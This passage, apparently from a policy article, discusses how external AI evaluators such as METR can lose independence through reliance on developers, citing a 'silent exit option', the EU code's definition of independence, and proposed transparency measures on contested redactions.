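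METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong relationships with companies influenced the design of its 2026 study and smaller decisions, including which redactions to contest. The companies also had what METR called a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without METR announcing it. This may have persuaded some to take part, but it makes the published results harder to interpret, because a company with worrying findings would have had the most reason to leave.

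The EU's code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. An evaluator could arguably meet this definition and still worry about losing access to the next model, so refusing payment only partly protects its independence.

A reviewer could publish the number of redactions it contested and how many of those disputes it lost, without describing the redacted contents. A developer could also agree in advance to let a second reviewer settle disputes, which would make it harder to punish the first reviewer for objecting. Both measures depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic was able to drop METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power. By contrast, a company that has signed the EU's code would break its commitments if it left a required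 section out of its report to the AI Office.
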